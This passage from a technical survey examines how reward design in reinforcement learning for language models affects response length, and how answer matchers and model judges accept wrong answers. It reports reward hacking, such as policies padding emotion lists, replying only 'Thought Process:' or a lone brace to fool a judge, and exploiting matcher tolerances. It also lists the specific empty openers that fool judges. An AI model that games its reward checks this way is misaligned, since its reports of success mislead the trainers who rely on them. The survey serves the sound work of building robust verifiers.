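A synonym doesn't change the score because it adds no new group. A word from a wrong group lowers the score by raising P, but the loss is small enough to make guessing worthwhile. Suppose the reference contains sadness and anger and the model has answered "sad", for an F1 of 0.67. Adding "gloomy" changes nothing, adding "angry" raises the score to 1, and adding "afraid" lowers it to 0.5. The possible gain is twice the possible loss, so a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above one in three. In general, adding a group raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. At a score of 0.68, about what the trained model reached, the threshold is 34%,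 so the policy can gain by listing some emotions that are probably wrong.

Using five wheels may add to this effect because each groups emotions differently. A near-synonym that is redundant on one wheel can match a new group on another.

The long lists added little to the model's score. It scored 68.39 without any control on length, and between 67.60 and 68.05 with three different penalties on the number of words, all of which stopped the overlong lists. A model that learned from the same data by imitation alone scored 62.84, so most of the gain from reinforcement learning remained when the lists were shorter. Scores on sentiment analysis fell slightly, which Lian and colleagues attribute partly to the model listing fine shades of emotion where "positive" or "negative" would have been enough.

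### Judged answers

Open-ended requests have no reference answer to match, so trainers often use a model to score the response. Singhal and colleagues had shown that much of the apparent progress with RLHF reward models can come from length. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* when they added such a score to RLVR. They trained Qwen3 base models on a mixture of mathematics, science questions and ordinary user conversations. A checker compared the mathematics and science answers with references, while a reward model with 72 billion parameters scored the responses in conversations from −5 to 5.

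The responses had separate sections for reasoning and for the answer, so Zeng and colleagues could measure each. On the conversations, without length control, the answers grew quickly while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The loss was token-level, so division by response length cannot explain this growth. When they added a length penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter than without the penalty.

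The questions with reference answers also seem to have limited the growth. In a run that used only conversations, both the reasoning and the answers grew abnormally after about 50 steps, and Zeng and colleagues stopped it at around step 150. That run also had the length penalty, but part of the penalty applied only when the answer was much longer than the reasoning, so the policy could avoid that part by padding its reasoning. The rest of the penalty stopped increasing once an answer passed 4,096 tokens.

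A rubric, which breaks quality down into separate criteria, can also favour length. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train models on medical, legal and financial questions. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for bad behaviour, and a model judge decides whether the response meets it. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the sum of all positive weights. The legal and financial questions, from a collection called PRBench, use a normalized variant.

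For example, a legal rubric might give 5 points for stating a deadline, 3 for mentioning an exception and 2 for suggesting a lawyer, and subtract 4 for inventing a precedent. A response that only states the deadline gets 5 of 10 points, a score of 0.5. Adding a sentence with a 30% chance of covering the exception raises the expected score by 0.09. The sentence lowers the score only if it triggers a negative criterion, because the rubric doesn't penalize length. Plesner and colleagues also trained without an effective KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept responses near their original length. Some growth is desirable, since advice that mentions the exception is better. The concern is text that the policy adds only because it might satisfy a criterion.

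### When a short response earns as much

A reward can also give the policy no reason to write out its reasoning. Zeng and colleagues report that models trained only on general requests often answered immediately or after only superficial reasoning. When Lian and colleagues removed the reasoning from both stages of training in the emotion task, the model produced only a list of emotion words, and its score improved.

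A small advantage for short responses is enough to start a decline in length. The token cap can create this advantage, because only long responses risk truncation, and so can a loss that divides by response length. Equal rewards alone do not make response length collapse, because an unbiased gradient does not favor any length.

The cosine reward explicitly favours short responses on easy questions. Above the 91% break-even point, the expected reward rises as the response gets shorter. If the policy can answer a question without any working, the bare answer gets the highest reward, close to 2. This is efficient for that question, but it becomes harmful if the policy also skips the working on questions that need it, or if the checker accepts a guess.

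### Telling useful growth from paid growth

The most direct test is to compare accuracy at different lengths. Tang and colleagues trained their trillion-parameter model to work at three levels of effort, which the user selects with a prompt:

| Effort | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | IMOAnswerBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 2,353 | 82.3% | 54.1% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.9% | 70.8% |
| High | 20,817 | 93.2% | 72.7% |

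On IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, the first 5,700 extra tokens raised the model's score by 16.7 percentage points, while the next 12,700 raised it by only 1.9. Yeo and colleagues found a similar limit to the benefit of extra length in training. With the same number of training samples, a context window of 8,000 tokens gave better results than one of 4,000 or 16,000. They suggest that the model needed more training to learn to use the 16,000-token window.

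AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark for open-ended answers, reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers, statistically adjusted for length. Zeng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the length penalty, scored 61.9 on this measure. The standard instruction-tuned version of the same model, with thinking mode off, scored 54.6. Longer answers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the lead of Zeng and colleagues' model.

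The cosine reward and the plain length reward both give wrong answers a higher score for padding, so the length of wrong answers is informative. Chen and colleagues found that, before their own training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's correct answers on AIME 2024 averaged 6,987 tokens and its wrong ones 13,401. Much of this gap may exist because hard questions lead to both long attempts and failures. It is therefore fairer to track the same questions through training and compare the lengths of right and wrong attempts at each one. Among other rewards, a loose format rule can encourage growth after the final answer, and a judge can encourage it in the answer section.

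Counting repeated sequences detects the crudest padding, and the share of responses that finish within the window shows when responses have started to run out of room before reaching an answer. Counts of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" are less reliable. When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly from the base model, accuracy rose steadily with no significant increase in such words. In another experiment, they discounted the reward for correctness by 1% per token, so tokens far from the end of the response received almost none of it. The model used "alternatively" more often because it was abandoning approaches too quickly, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 47.9% instead of 57.8%.

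Responses can also grow because they are returning to an earlier length. In the run from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, responses first became shorter and then longer again, but never exceeded the base model's length. As they lengthened, the policy moved closer to the base model. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was pulling it back, in which case the growth was not a sign of newly learned reasoning.

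Correlations like these don't show what caused the growth. Changing the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same gives stronger evidence. Lian and colleagues' penalties shortened the lists and lowered the score by less than one point, so the extra words had contributed almost nothing. Yeo and colleagues' repetition penalty shortened the reasoning and improved the results, so the repetition had been harmful.

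## Penalties and limits that restrain length

Every training run limits length with a token cap. Many trainers also subtract a length penalty from the reward, state a target length in the prompt, or fine-tune the model on its own shortest solutions. Most of these methods save tokens, but whether they reduce accuracy depends on the details of the formula and on which model is used for comparison.

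### Responses that reach the cap

By default, a truncated response gets the same reward as a wrong answer. GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so when a response is cut off a few lines before a correct answer, training makes all of its steps less likely. *DAPO* suggests that noise from these penalties was disrupting its training run. It first tests overlong filtering, which leaves truncated responses out of the loss. With this change, training became more stable and accuracy rose.

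They then added a soft penalty that starts before the cap. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and a response of L tokens also receives:

- 0 if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L)/4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 if the response runs past 20,480, where the trainer cuts it off

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 16,384 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
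| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty zone and loses 0.5. It still scores higher than any wrong answer, since the penalty never exceeds 1 and the reward gap between right and wrong answers is 2.

DAPO's trainers added their techniques one at a time to a model with 32 billion parameters and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 after each:

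| Technique added | AIME 2024 | Concerns length? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain GRPO) | 30% | |
| Overlong filtering | 36% | Yes |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38% | No |
| Soft penalty | 41% | Yes |
| Token-level loss | 42% | Yes |
| Discarding unanimous groups | 50% | No |

The steps that concern length account for 10 of the 20 points. Each figure is the gain from adding a technique to the ones before it, so a different order could have divided the credit differently. AIME also has only 30 questions, so one point is less than a third of a question.

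Later work found that masking helps mainly when the cap is short. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares masking truncated responses with penalizing them in four successive training stages of a 7-billion-parameter model. At a cap of 8,000 tokens, which about 30% of responses exceeded at first, masking was clearly better. The benefit shrank at 16,000 and had nearly vanished at 24,000. At 32,000, penalizing them scored higher, with 71.4% against 70.2% on AIME 2024 and 48.0% against 45.1% on a set of programming problems.

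*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters and offers an explanation. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, many truncated responses contained sound reasoning that needed more tokens to finish. With a cap of 20,000, truncated responses were more often repetitive text that would never have ended, so penalizing them introduced little noise.

Masking truncated responses can also remove the incentive to finish. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run that left them out of both the loss and the group average. Accuracy among finished responses rose, but overall training accuracy fell and the share of truncated responses grew steadily. Under this rule, a wrong answer to a hard question gets a negative advantage while an unfinished one gets none, so training favors running out of tokens over answering wrongly. The report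 found no accuracy gain from masking in later tests with 32,000 tokens, which conflicts with the benefit that *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports for its first stage.

A temporary short cap on response length can be useful. During the stage of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* capped at 8,000 tokens, average length fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped from 48.4% to 44.6%. After the next stage, capped at 16,000 tokens, the model reached 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for a model that had skipped the 8,000-token stage.

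### Target lengths in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow a length that the user requests. They added an instruction to each question to think for n tokens, and drew n at random between 100 and 4,000. Their first version, L1-Exact, uses the reward

r = c − 0.0003 × |n − L|

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. A miss of more than 3,333 tokens costs more than a correct answer earns. With a target of 500, for example, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores −0.05, while a wrong answer of exactly 500 tokens scores 0.

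The second version, L1-Max, treats n as an upper limit:

r = c × clip(α(n − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer at the limit earns 0.5. The reward rises to 1 for a correct answer 1,667 tokens under the limit and falls to 0 for one 1,667 tokens over it. A wrong answer always earns 0, so it never earns more than a correct one, and it earns the same only when the correct one is at least 1,667 tokens over the limit.

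The average length came within about 3% of the target on mathematics but missed it by 20% to 40% on other subjects. These errors are calculated from averages, so responses that are too long and too short cancel out. L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained without targets, and L1-Max matched that model's accuracy.

For that comparison, Aggarwal and Welleck trained both models with a 4,000-token context, which is an important control. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that most length-control methods train with a much shorter context than the original model had, typically 4,000 tokens instead of 16,000 to 24,000. The short context alone may lead the model to write less, regardless of the length reward.

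The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean reasoning model with both rewards, using L1-Exact for about 300 steps and L1-Max for 100, with five limits between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens.

The method worked less well at a larger scale. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) applied the L1-Exact reward to a 32-billion-parameter model, with length targets from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens in their main run. Rewards for mathematics and programming rose, but the length penalty fell much more slowly than in their trials with smaller models, and the model never learned to meet its length targets. They thought the runs were too short, and wondered whether a heavier penalty would have helped.

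GRPO's group average suggests another explanation. All rollouts in a group share the same target. If every one of them exceeds it, subtracting the mean reward leaves

(cᵢ − mean of c) − α(Lᵢ − mean of L)

and n has disappeared. The policy gets the same push towards shorter responses whether the prompt asked for 2,000 tokens or 4,000. It can learn what the number means only once some rollouts fall below the target, which takes longer for a model that starts with long responses. A heavier penalty would speed up the shortening without making the target any more visible.

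### Adding and multiplying

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares adding a length term to the correctness reward with multiplying the two. Suppose four rollouts average 3,000 tokens. The additive version subtracts 0.25 for every 1,000 tokens. The multiplicative version uses the paper's proposed factor, 1/(1 + αL/mean length), where L is the rollout's length and α is 0.5 here.

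| Rollout | Tokens | Additive reward | Advantage | Multiplicative reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 6,000 | −0.50 | −0.53 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.96 |
| Wrong | 3,000 | −0.75 | −1.07 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

With the additive penalty, the short wrong answer scores higher than the long correct one, so training makes the correct one less likely. The multiplicative form gives any correct answer a higher score than any wrong one.

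Additive length penalties only sometimes rank a correct answer below a wrong one. Here, that happens when the correct answer is more than 4,000 tokens longer. DAPO's soft penalty cannot reverse the ranking because its range is smaller than the reward gap between right and wrong answers.

The two rewards differ more generally when every answer in a group is wrong. An additive penalty then trains on length alone, as Chen and colleagues' length reward did, except that the policy gets a higher reward by stopping sooner. The multiplicative reward is zero for every rollout, so the group contributes nothing to training. The penalty from Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, scores each response by where its length falls between the shortest and longest in the group, and it also applies to wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that a run with this penalty collapsed because the penalty was independent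 of correctness.

They compared several methods after 800 training steps:

| Method | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO without a penalty | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Truncation at 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Penalty on correct answers only, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Multiplicative | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

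Truncation mainly lowered scores on AIME, the harder benchmark. The length penalty on correct answers hardly affected AIME but lowered the MATH-500 score by 27 points, even though it could never give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one. Rewarding correct answers more than wrong ones is therefore not enough to prevent a length penalty from hurting performance.

### Easy and hard questions

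Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, examine a penalty of this kind, in which a correct answer earns 1 − γL and a wrong one earns 0. If k of G rollouts are correct and their average length is M, the advantage of a correct answer before division by the standard deviation is

(1 − k/G) − γ(Lᵢ − (k/G)M)

The formula compares Lᵢ with only a fraction of M, the average length of a correct answer, because the wrong answers contribute zeros to the group average. With two correct answers out of eight and M = 4,000, the comparison length is 1,000, so a correct answer of average length is penalized for 3,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline. They also identify a difficulty mismatch, in which a single γ can suppress reasoning that hard questions require while leaving redundant text on easy ones.

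The dilution is less harmful than it looks. For a correct answer of average length, the expression simplifies to (1 − k/G)(1 − γM), which stays positive as long as the penalty is smaller than the reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then removes much of the remaining effect. If only one rollout is correct, its advantage is √(G − 1) regardless of its length, provided its reward is positive. If all are correct, γ cancels, so even a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. The plain penalty is thus weakest on the hardest questions and strongest on the easiest, the reverse of the mismatch Peng and colleagues describe.

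Their own results fit this account fairly well. They trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with GRPO and a linear length penalty. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, responses shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224 and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.5%, perhaps because habits learned on easy questions carried over.

Peng and colleagues instead compute separate advantages for correctness and length. The length advantage compares correct answers only with each other, and they multiply it by the share of correct rollouts, so it shrinks on hard questions. They also leave out the division by the standard deviation, so the penalty stays small on easy questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 68.5% accuracy and 4,908 tokens per response with this method, compared with 68.1% and 6,061 tokens when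 trained without a penalty.

A correct answer can also get a negative advantage just because it is longer than other correct answers. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, along with the opposite one, in which wrong answers get a positive advantage. They give truncated responses a reward of −1 and other wrong answers 0, so in a group of two truncated responses and two finished wrong answers, the finished ones get an advantage of +1. To prevent both problems, they raise the advantage of every correct answer to at least the smallest positive value in the group and cap the advantage of wrong answers at 0.

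The full method also gives less weight to text after the correct answer first appears. Training with it shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's responses by about 39%. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary GRPO on AIME 2024 (52.7% versus 55.0%) and AIME 2025 (39.2% versus 42.0%), but slightly higher on two easier benchmarks.

Graded rewards make it more likely that an advantage will change sign, because the quality scores within a group are often close together. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied the multiplicative factor of Li and colleagues to stored groups of responses. The factor reversed the sign of 11.73% of advantages under graded scores, but only 0.30% when they converted the same scores to pass or fail. Their alternative computes advantages from quality alone, then adds a brevity bonus only to responses with a positive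 advantage. With responses about a third shorter, a 4-billion-parameter model kept all of its average quality gain from reinforcement learning, compared with 75.5% under the multiplicative method.

### Truncation with a repaired optimizer

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that researchers have put too much effort into designing penalties. The NVIDIA team simply truncated responses at 4,000 tokens, gave zero reward to any that exceeded the limit, and adapted the training algorithm to this. Punishing truncated responses is the main training signal when the goal is to shorten reasoning, although DAPO's trainers, who wanted to encourage long reasoning, had seen it as noise.

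They identified three faults. Truncation makes rewards vary more within each group, which makes GRPO's standard deviation less reliable, so they divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. Clipping mostly limited the updates for unlikely words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning, so they raised the upper clipping limit. Finally, nearly half of the questions initially had no rewarded responses, mainly because all 16 were too long, and later about 40% had only rewarded ones, so they discarded both kinds of group. When they kept these groups, responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the cap. The last two fixes come from DAPO, and in its own tests they added 10 points on AIME.

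| Model | Average tokens | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 10,499 | 29.8% |
| After DLER | 2,466 (−77%) | 34.4% |
| With caps by difficulty | 2,106 (−80%) | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 7,747 | 55.4% |
| After DLER | 2,405 (−69%) | 55.6% |
| With caps by difficulty | 2,167 (−73%) | 53.9% |

The version that sets caps by difficulty allows 2,000 tokens for questions the model usually solves and 4,000 for the rest. Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried the cosine penalty, L1-Max and another published penalty with their repaired algorithm. Each balanced length and accuracy differently, but none was clearly better than truncation. Truncation also uses less compute, since the trainer can stop generating at the cap.

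These gains are relative to the model before training. Li and colleagues made a stricter comparison, with GRPO that had no length limit. Truncation at 4,000 tokens gave 32.5% on AIME 2024, close to the 34.4% of DLER's smaller model, but unrestricted GRPO reached 41.0%. Truncation can therefore improve on the starting model and still lose much of the improvement that reinforcement learning without a length limit would have produced.

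Liu, Dong and colleagues reply that short responses let users sample more of them in the same time. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 128 responses in 52 seconds, less time than the original model needed for one. At least one of the 128 was correct on 80% of the AIME questions, though someone still has to pick out a correct response.

Llama-Nemotron-8B, a stronger model, did lose accuracy. Under a 6,000-token cap, its responses became 55% shorter and its AIME 2024 score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The team attributed the drop to public training data that was too easy for this model. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model. That version scored 66.7%, with responses still 46% shorter than the original's.

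### Learning from the shortest solutions

Tang and colleagues shortened the responses of their trillion-parameter model without a length penalty. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, they sampled several solutions to each question and kept the shortest correct one. They then had the model review that solution and remove passages it marked as redundant. Finally, they fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened solutions for three epochs.

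Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.1% on AIME 2026 and from 59.3% to 63.8% on IMOAnswerBench. Part of the gain may be unrelated to length, because the fresh start also removed numerical differences that had built up between the rollout and training software. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model used an average of 6,368 tokens on AIME problems that it and four other models all solved, less than half of what the others used.

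Tang and colleagues then taught the model its three levels of effort by pairing prompts with token caps of 4,000, 16,000 or 64,000. At the highest level, the model scored 91.4% on AIME 2026, down from 93.2% for the model from the previous stage with the same extension of its context window. The team suspects that training on the shorter levels weakened the longest one.

### Searching for the best length

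In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with length penalties of different kinds and strengths in otherwise identical set-ups. In many cases, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per response. When trained without a penalty, it used more than 12,000 tokens per response and scored 19.5%. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, which did as well without a penalty as in its best penalized run, or slightly better.

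They also sampled several answers to each question and checked whether the most frequent one was correct. This measure kept improving with length, even where average accuracy stalled or fell. Longer responses reached the right answer more often than any other answer, but their answers varied more. For example, if four of ten attempts give the right answer and the other six all differ, the most frequent answer is correct although average accuracy is only 40%. The best length therefore depends on whether the user takes a single response or the most frequent answer from many.

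*Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) builds this idea into the reward. It assumes that each question has an optimal response length, which it estimates from the lengths of correct answers. On easy questions, it rewards responses shorter than this estimate and penalizes longer ones. On hard questions, it does the opposite. The rule for hard questions resembles the cosine reward, which led models to repeat themselves on those questions.

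### When the penalty becomes the target

Under GRPO, even a fixed per-token penalty keeps favoring shorter responses to easy questions, however short they already are. When every response in a group is correct, those shorter than the group average get a positive advantage, and nothing in the reward counteracts this until the shortest responses start to fail.

Penalties that count particular features allow a different kind of evasion. Tan and colleagues measure redundancy by counting transition phrases and words of self-reflection, so a policy could lower its penalty by omitting those words while still making the redundant checks.

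Even when the length penalty is multiplicative, a model can earn more by trading accuracy for brevity. In the worked example, a correct answer earns 0.75 at 2,000 tokens and 0.5 at 6,000. If 6,000-token attempts succeed 90% of the time and 2,000-token attempts 65%, the long attempts earn 0.45 on average and the short ones 0.49, so training favours the less accurate approach. A lenient checker makes this worse, because a short wrong guess that it accepts earns as much as a correct solution of the same length.

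## What answer matchers and model judges wrongly accept

Model judges accept wrong answers more often than answer-matching programs, which mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In several training runs, the policy ended up writing almost nothing and still received high rewards from a model judge.

### The three steps of an answer matcher

A matcher extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it by removing differences that don't affect its meaning, and compares the result with the reference answer.

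Extraction fails when the answer is not where the program looks for it. If the program looks for a boxed answer and the response to the prime-number question ends with "so the sum is 77", the program finds nothing and the response earns 0. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) put "The answer is" in front of correct answers, and three widely used matchers accepted only 28%, 40% and 49% of them.

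Normalisation fails on small differences in typing. Two configurations of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library accept the code for ½ but reject it when a full stop follows. Comparison fails when two correct answers look different. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a matcher that rejected 45° as the answer to a question about an angle when the reference answer was π/4.

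Huang and colleagues measured these errors on responses to questions from four mathematics training sets. Their oracle was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which they checked against two human annotators and found to agree closely. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and all three matchers they tested scored at least 0.99 in mathematics. Recall is the share of correct responses that the matcher accepts, and it was lower, especially on a set of general science questions:

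| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The verl matcher mostly compares strings, while the other two can parse mathematical notation. Recall also fell as the responding models got stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the harder questions, whose answers matchers often misjudge.

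Xin's September 2026 audit rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so no oracle is needed to know that every rejection is an error. A string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project accepted 95.2% of the rewrites, a three-stage cascade 87.3%, Math-Verify in its default configuration 79.9%, and Math-Verify set to read plain expressions 53.8%. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on half of all pairs. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the default configuration's failures. The cascade accepted every rewrite it finished checking, but it crashed or timed out on the rest.

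These percentages don't predict error rates in training. Xin scored each matcher only on the forms it is meant to handle, so the four figures cover somewhat different sets, and real policies do not produce every rewrite equally often. A policy can also learn to avoid some of these errors. If some rollouts end with a full stop and others don't, training favours the ones that pass. But if every rollout in a group writes 45° and the matcher requires π/4, all of them receive a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question.

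### Where matchers are lenient

Xin also tested whether the four matchers accept answers that are off by one. Three rejected every such answer. The fourth, the cascade, accepted none in the 1,081 tests where the reference answer was below 10,000, but accepted all of them in the 206 tests where it was 10,000 or more.

The cause is its second stage, which compares numerical values with a relative tolerance of 1 in 10,000. An answer that is off by one from a reference value N has a relative error of 1/N, which is within the tolerance once N reaches 10,000. This threshold can't be seen in the overall error rate of 16%.

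The same tolerance accepts any answer that is correct to five significant figures. A policy could therefore earn the full reward for a good approximation when the question asks for an exact count. Xin ran no training, so it is unclear how much harm this would do. Since the exact answer earns the same reward, the policy gains from approximating only where estimating is easier than computing the exact answer.

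Leniency at the extraction step could be more damaging. If a matcher accepts any response that contains the reference answer, a response that lists every whole number from 0 to 999 would pass every AIME question, because all AIME answers are in that range. If the matcher looks only for matching characters, a response that concludes "17" would also pass when the reference answer is 7.

A checker that grades only the last number in a response removes most of the benefit of listing several answers. But it still accepts "either 75 or 77" for the prime-number question, where the correct answer is 77, and it rejects "77, which I checked in 2 ways".

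The emotion model that Lian and colleagues trained learned to write long lists, even though each wrong entry slightly lowered its reward. A rule that accepts any match would not penalize wrong entries, so the incentive to write long lists would be stronger. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xin reports how often a policy learns to list several answers to a mathematics question, so the size of this problem in practice is unclear.

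### How easily model judges accept

A model judge can recognise that 45° equals π/4, but it also accepts more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. One exception in their survey is a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

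Judges accept some responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" and the phrase "Thought process:". They submitted each one as the entire response to thousands of questions, with the reference answer in the judge's prompt. They also used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

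| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-sub RM (7B, trained as a judge) | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier (1.5B, trained as a judge) | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |

The worst case is the highest rate for any of the ten responses on any of the five datasets. A judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to these rates. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more often than the 7-billion-parameter version did, yet it accepted empty responses about five times as often. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer judges.

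Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. A judge that did this and solved the question correctly would accept any response. To test this explanation, they removed the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's rate of wrong acceptances fell from 87.6% to 0 on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions, so the explanation cannot cover every case.

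### Three training runs

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, and using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved rapidly away from its starting point despite a KL penalty.

They then put 5,000 new questions to the trained policy. Nearly all of its replies were openers that contained no answer. It replied only "Thought Process:" to 94.26% of the questions, and most of its other replies were openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these openers. A policy that tried to answer would have needed to solve about nine questions in ten to get the same reward.

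Huang and colleagues saw a policy hack a checker that they had fine-tuned to be more accurate. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had it judge answers to 1,000 questions. They kept the roughly 20,000 judgments that agreed with GPT-4o and fine-tuned the model on them. On responses that Math-Verify had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the model's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

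They then used the judge model in GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR mathematics questions. Math-Verify checked each response first, and the judge model scored only the responses that Math-Verify rejected. At each checkpoint, they sampled responses to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o score them for comparison. The training reward stayed close to the reward based on GPT-4o's scores until about iteration 450. The training reward then rose sharply, and the GPT-4o reward soon fell steeply.

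The policy had found two kinds of wrong answer that the checker accepted: a single symbol, such as an opening brace, and a long string of random characters. On a question whose answer was 0.3, the checker treated a lone opening brace as the set {0.3} in its reasoning and concluded that it was equivalent to the reference answer.

The same thing happened on two other datasets. The table compares training on Math-Verify alone with training on Math-Verify and the fine-tuned checker:

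| Training questions | Benchmark accuracy, Math-Verify alone | With the fine-tuned checker | Reward leaves the oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0% | 55.6% | Near iteration 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7% | 55.5% | Near iteration 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4% | 35.9% | Near iteration 200 |

The mathematics scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they exclude the later collapse on DeepScaleR. On the science questions, the trained policy finished slightly below the base model's 36.4%.

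Both studies describe single runs for each setting. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) repeated their experiment with ten random seeds. They used GRPO to train a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 500 MATH problems, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge. They called a run collapsed if at least 200 of its 8,000 responses were false positives. Five of the ten runs on MATH collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K. Across all 20 runs, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs.

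"Collapse" overstates what happened in some of these runs, since 200 false positives are only 2.5% of the responses. On GSM8K, one run had 5,629 false positives. Its responses had become empty, and 93% of those the judge accepted were wrong. The other two runs had 275 and 236 false positives, and about 80% of their accepted responses were correct. A few runs therefore account for most of the false positives, including most of the empty ones.

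The oracle in these runs was itself lenient, counting a response as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the text or if the two matched numerically. It could therefore miss some false positives. It could also label some correct answers as false positives, because it would mark a correct answer in different notation as wrong. Neither error affects the main finding, because an empty output cannot contain the answer.

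GRPO makes this kind of collapse hard to reverse. An empty response is a single end-of-response token, and because the original loss divides by length, that token gets as much weight as all the tokens of a 200-token solution together. An accepted empty response therefore strongly changes the policy's choice of first token. Once all four rollouts for a question are empty, the judge will usually give them the same verdict, so the group contributes no gradient, even if the judge rejects them all.

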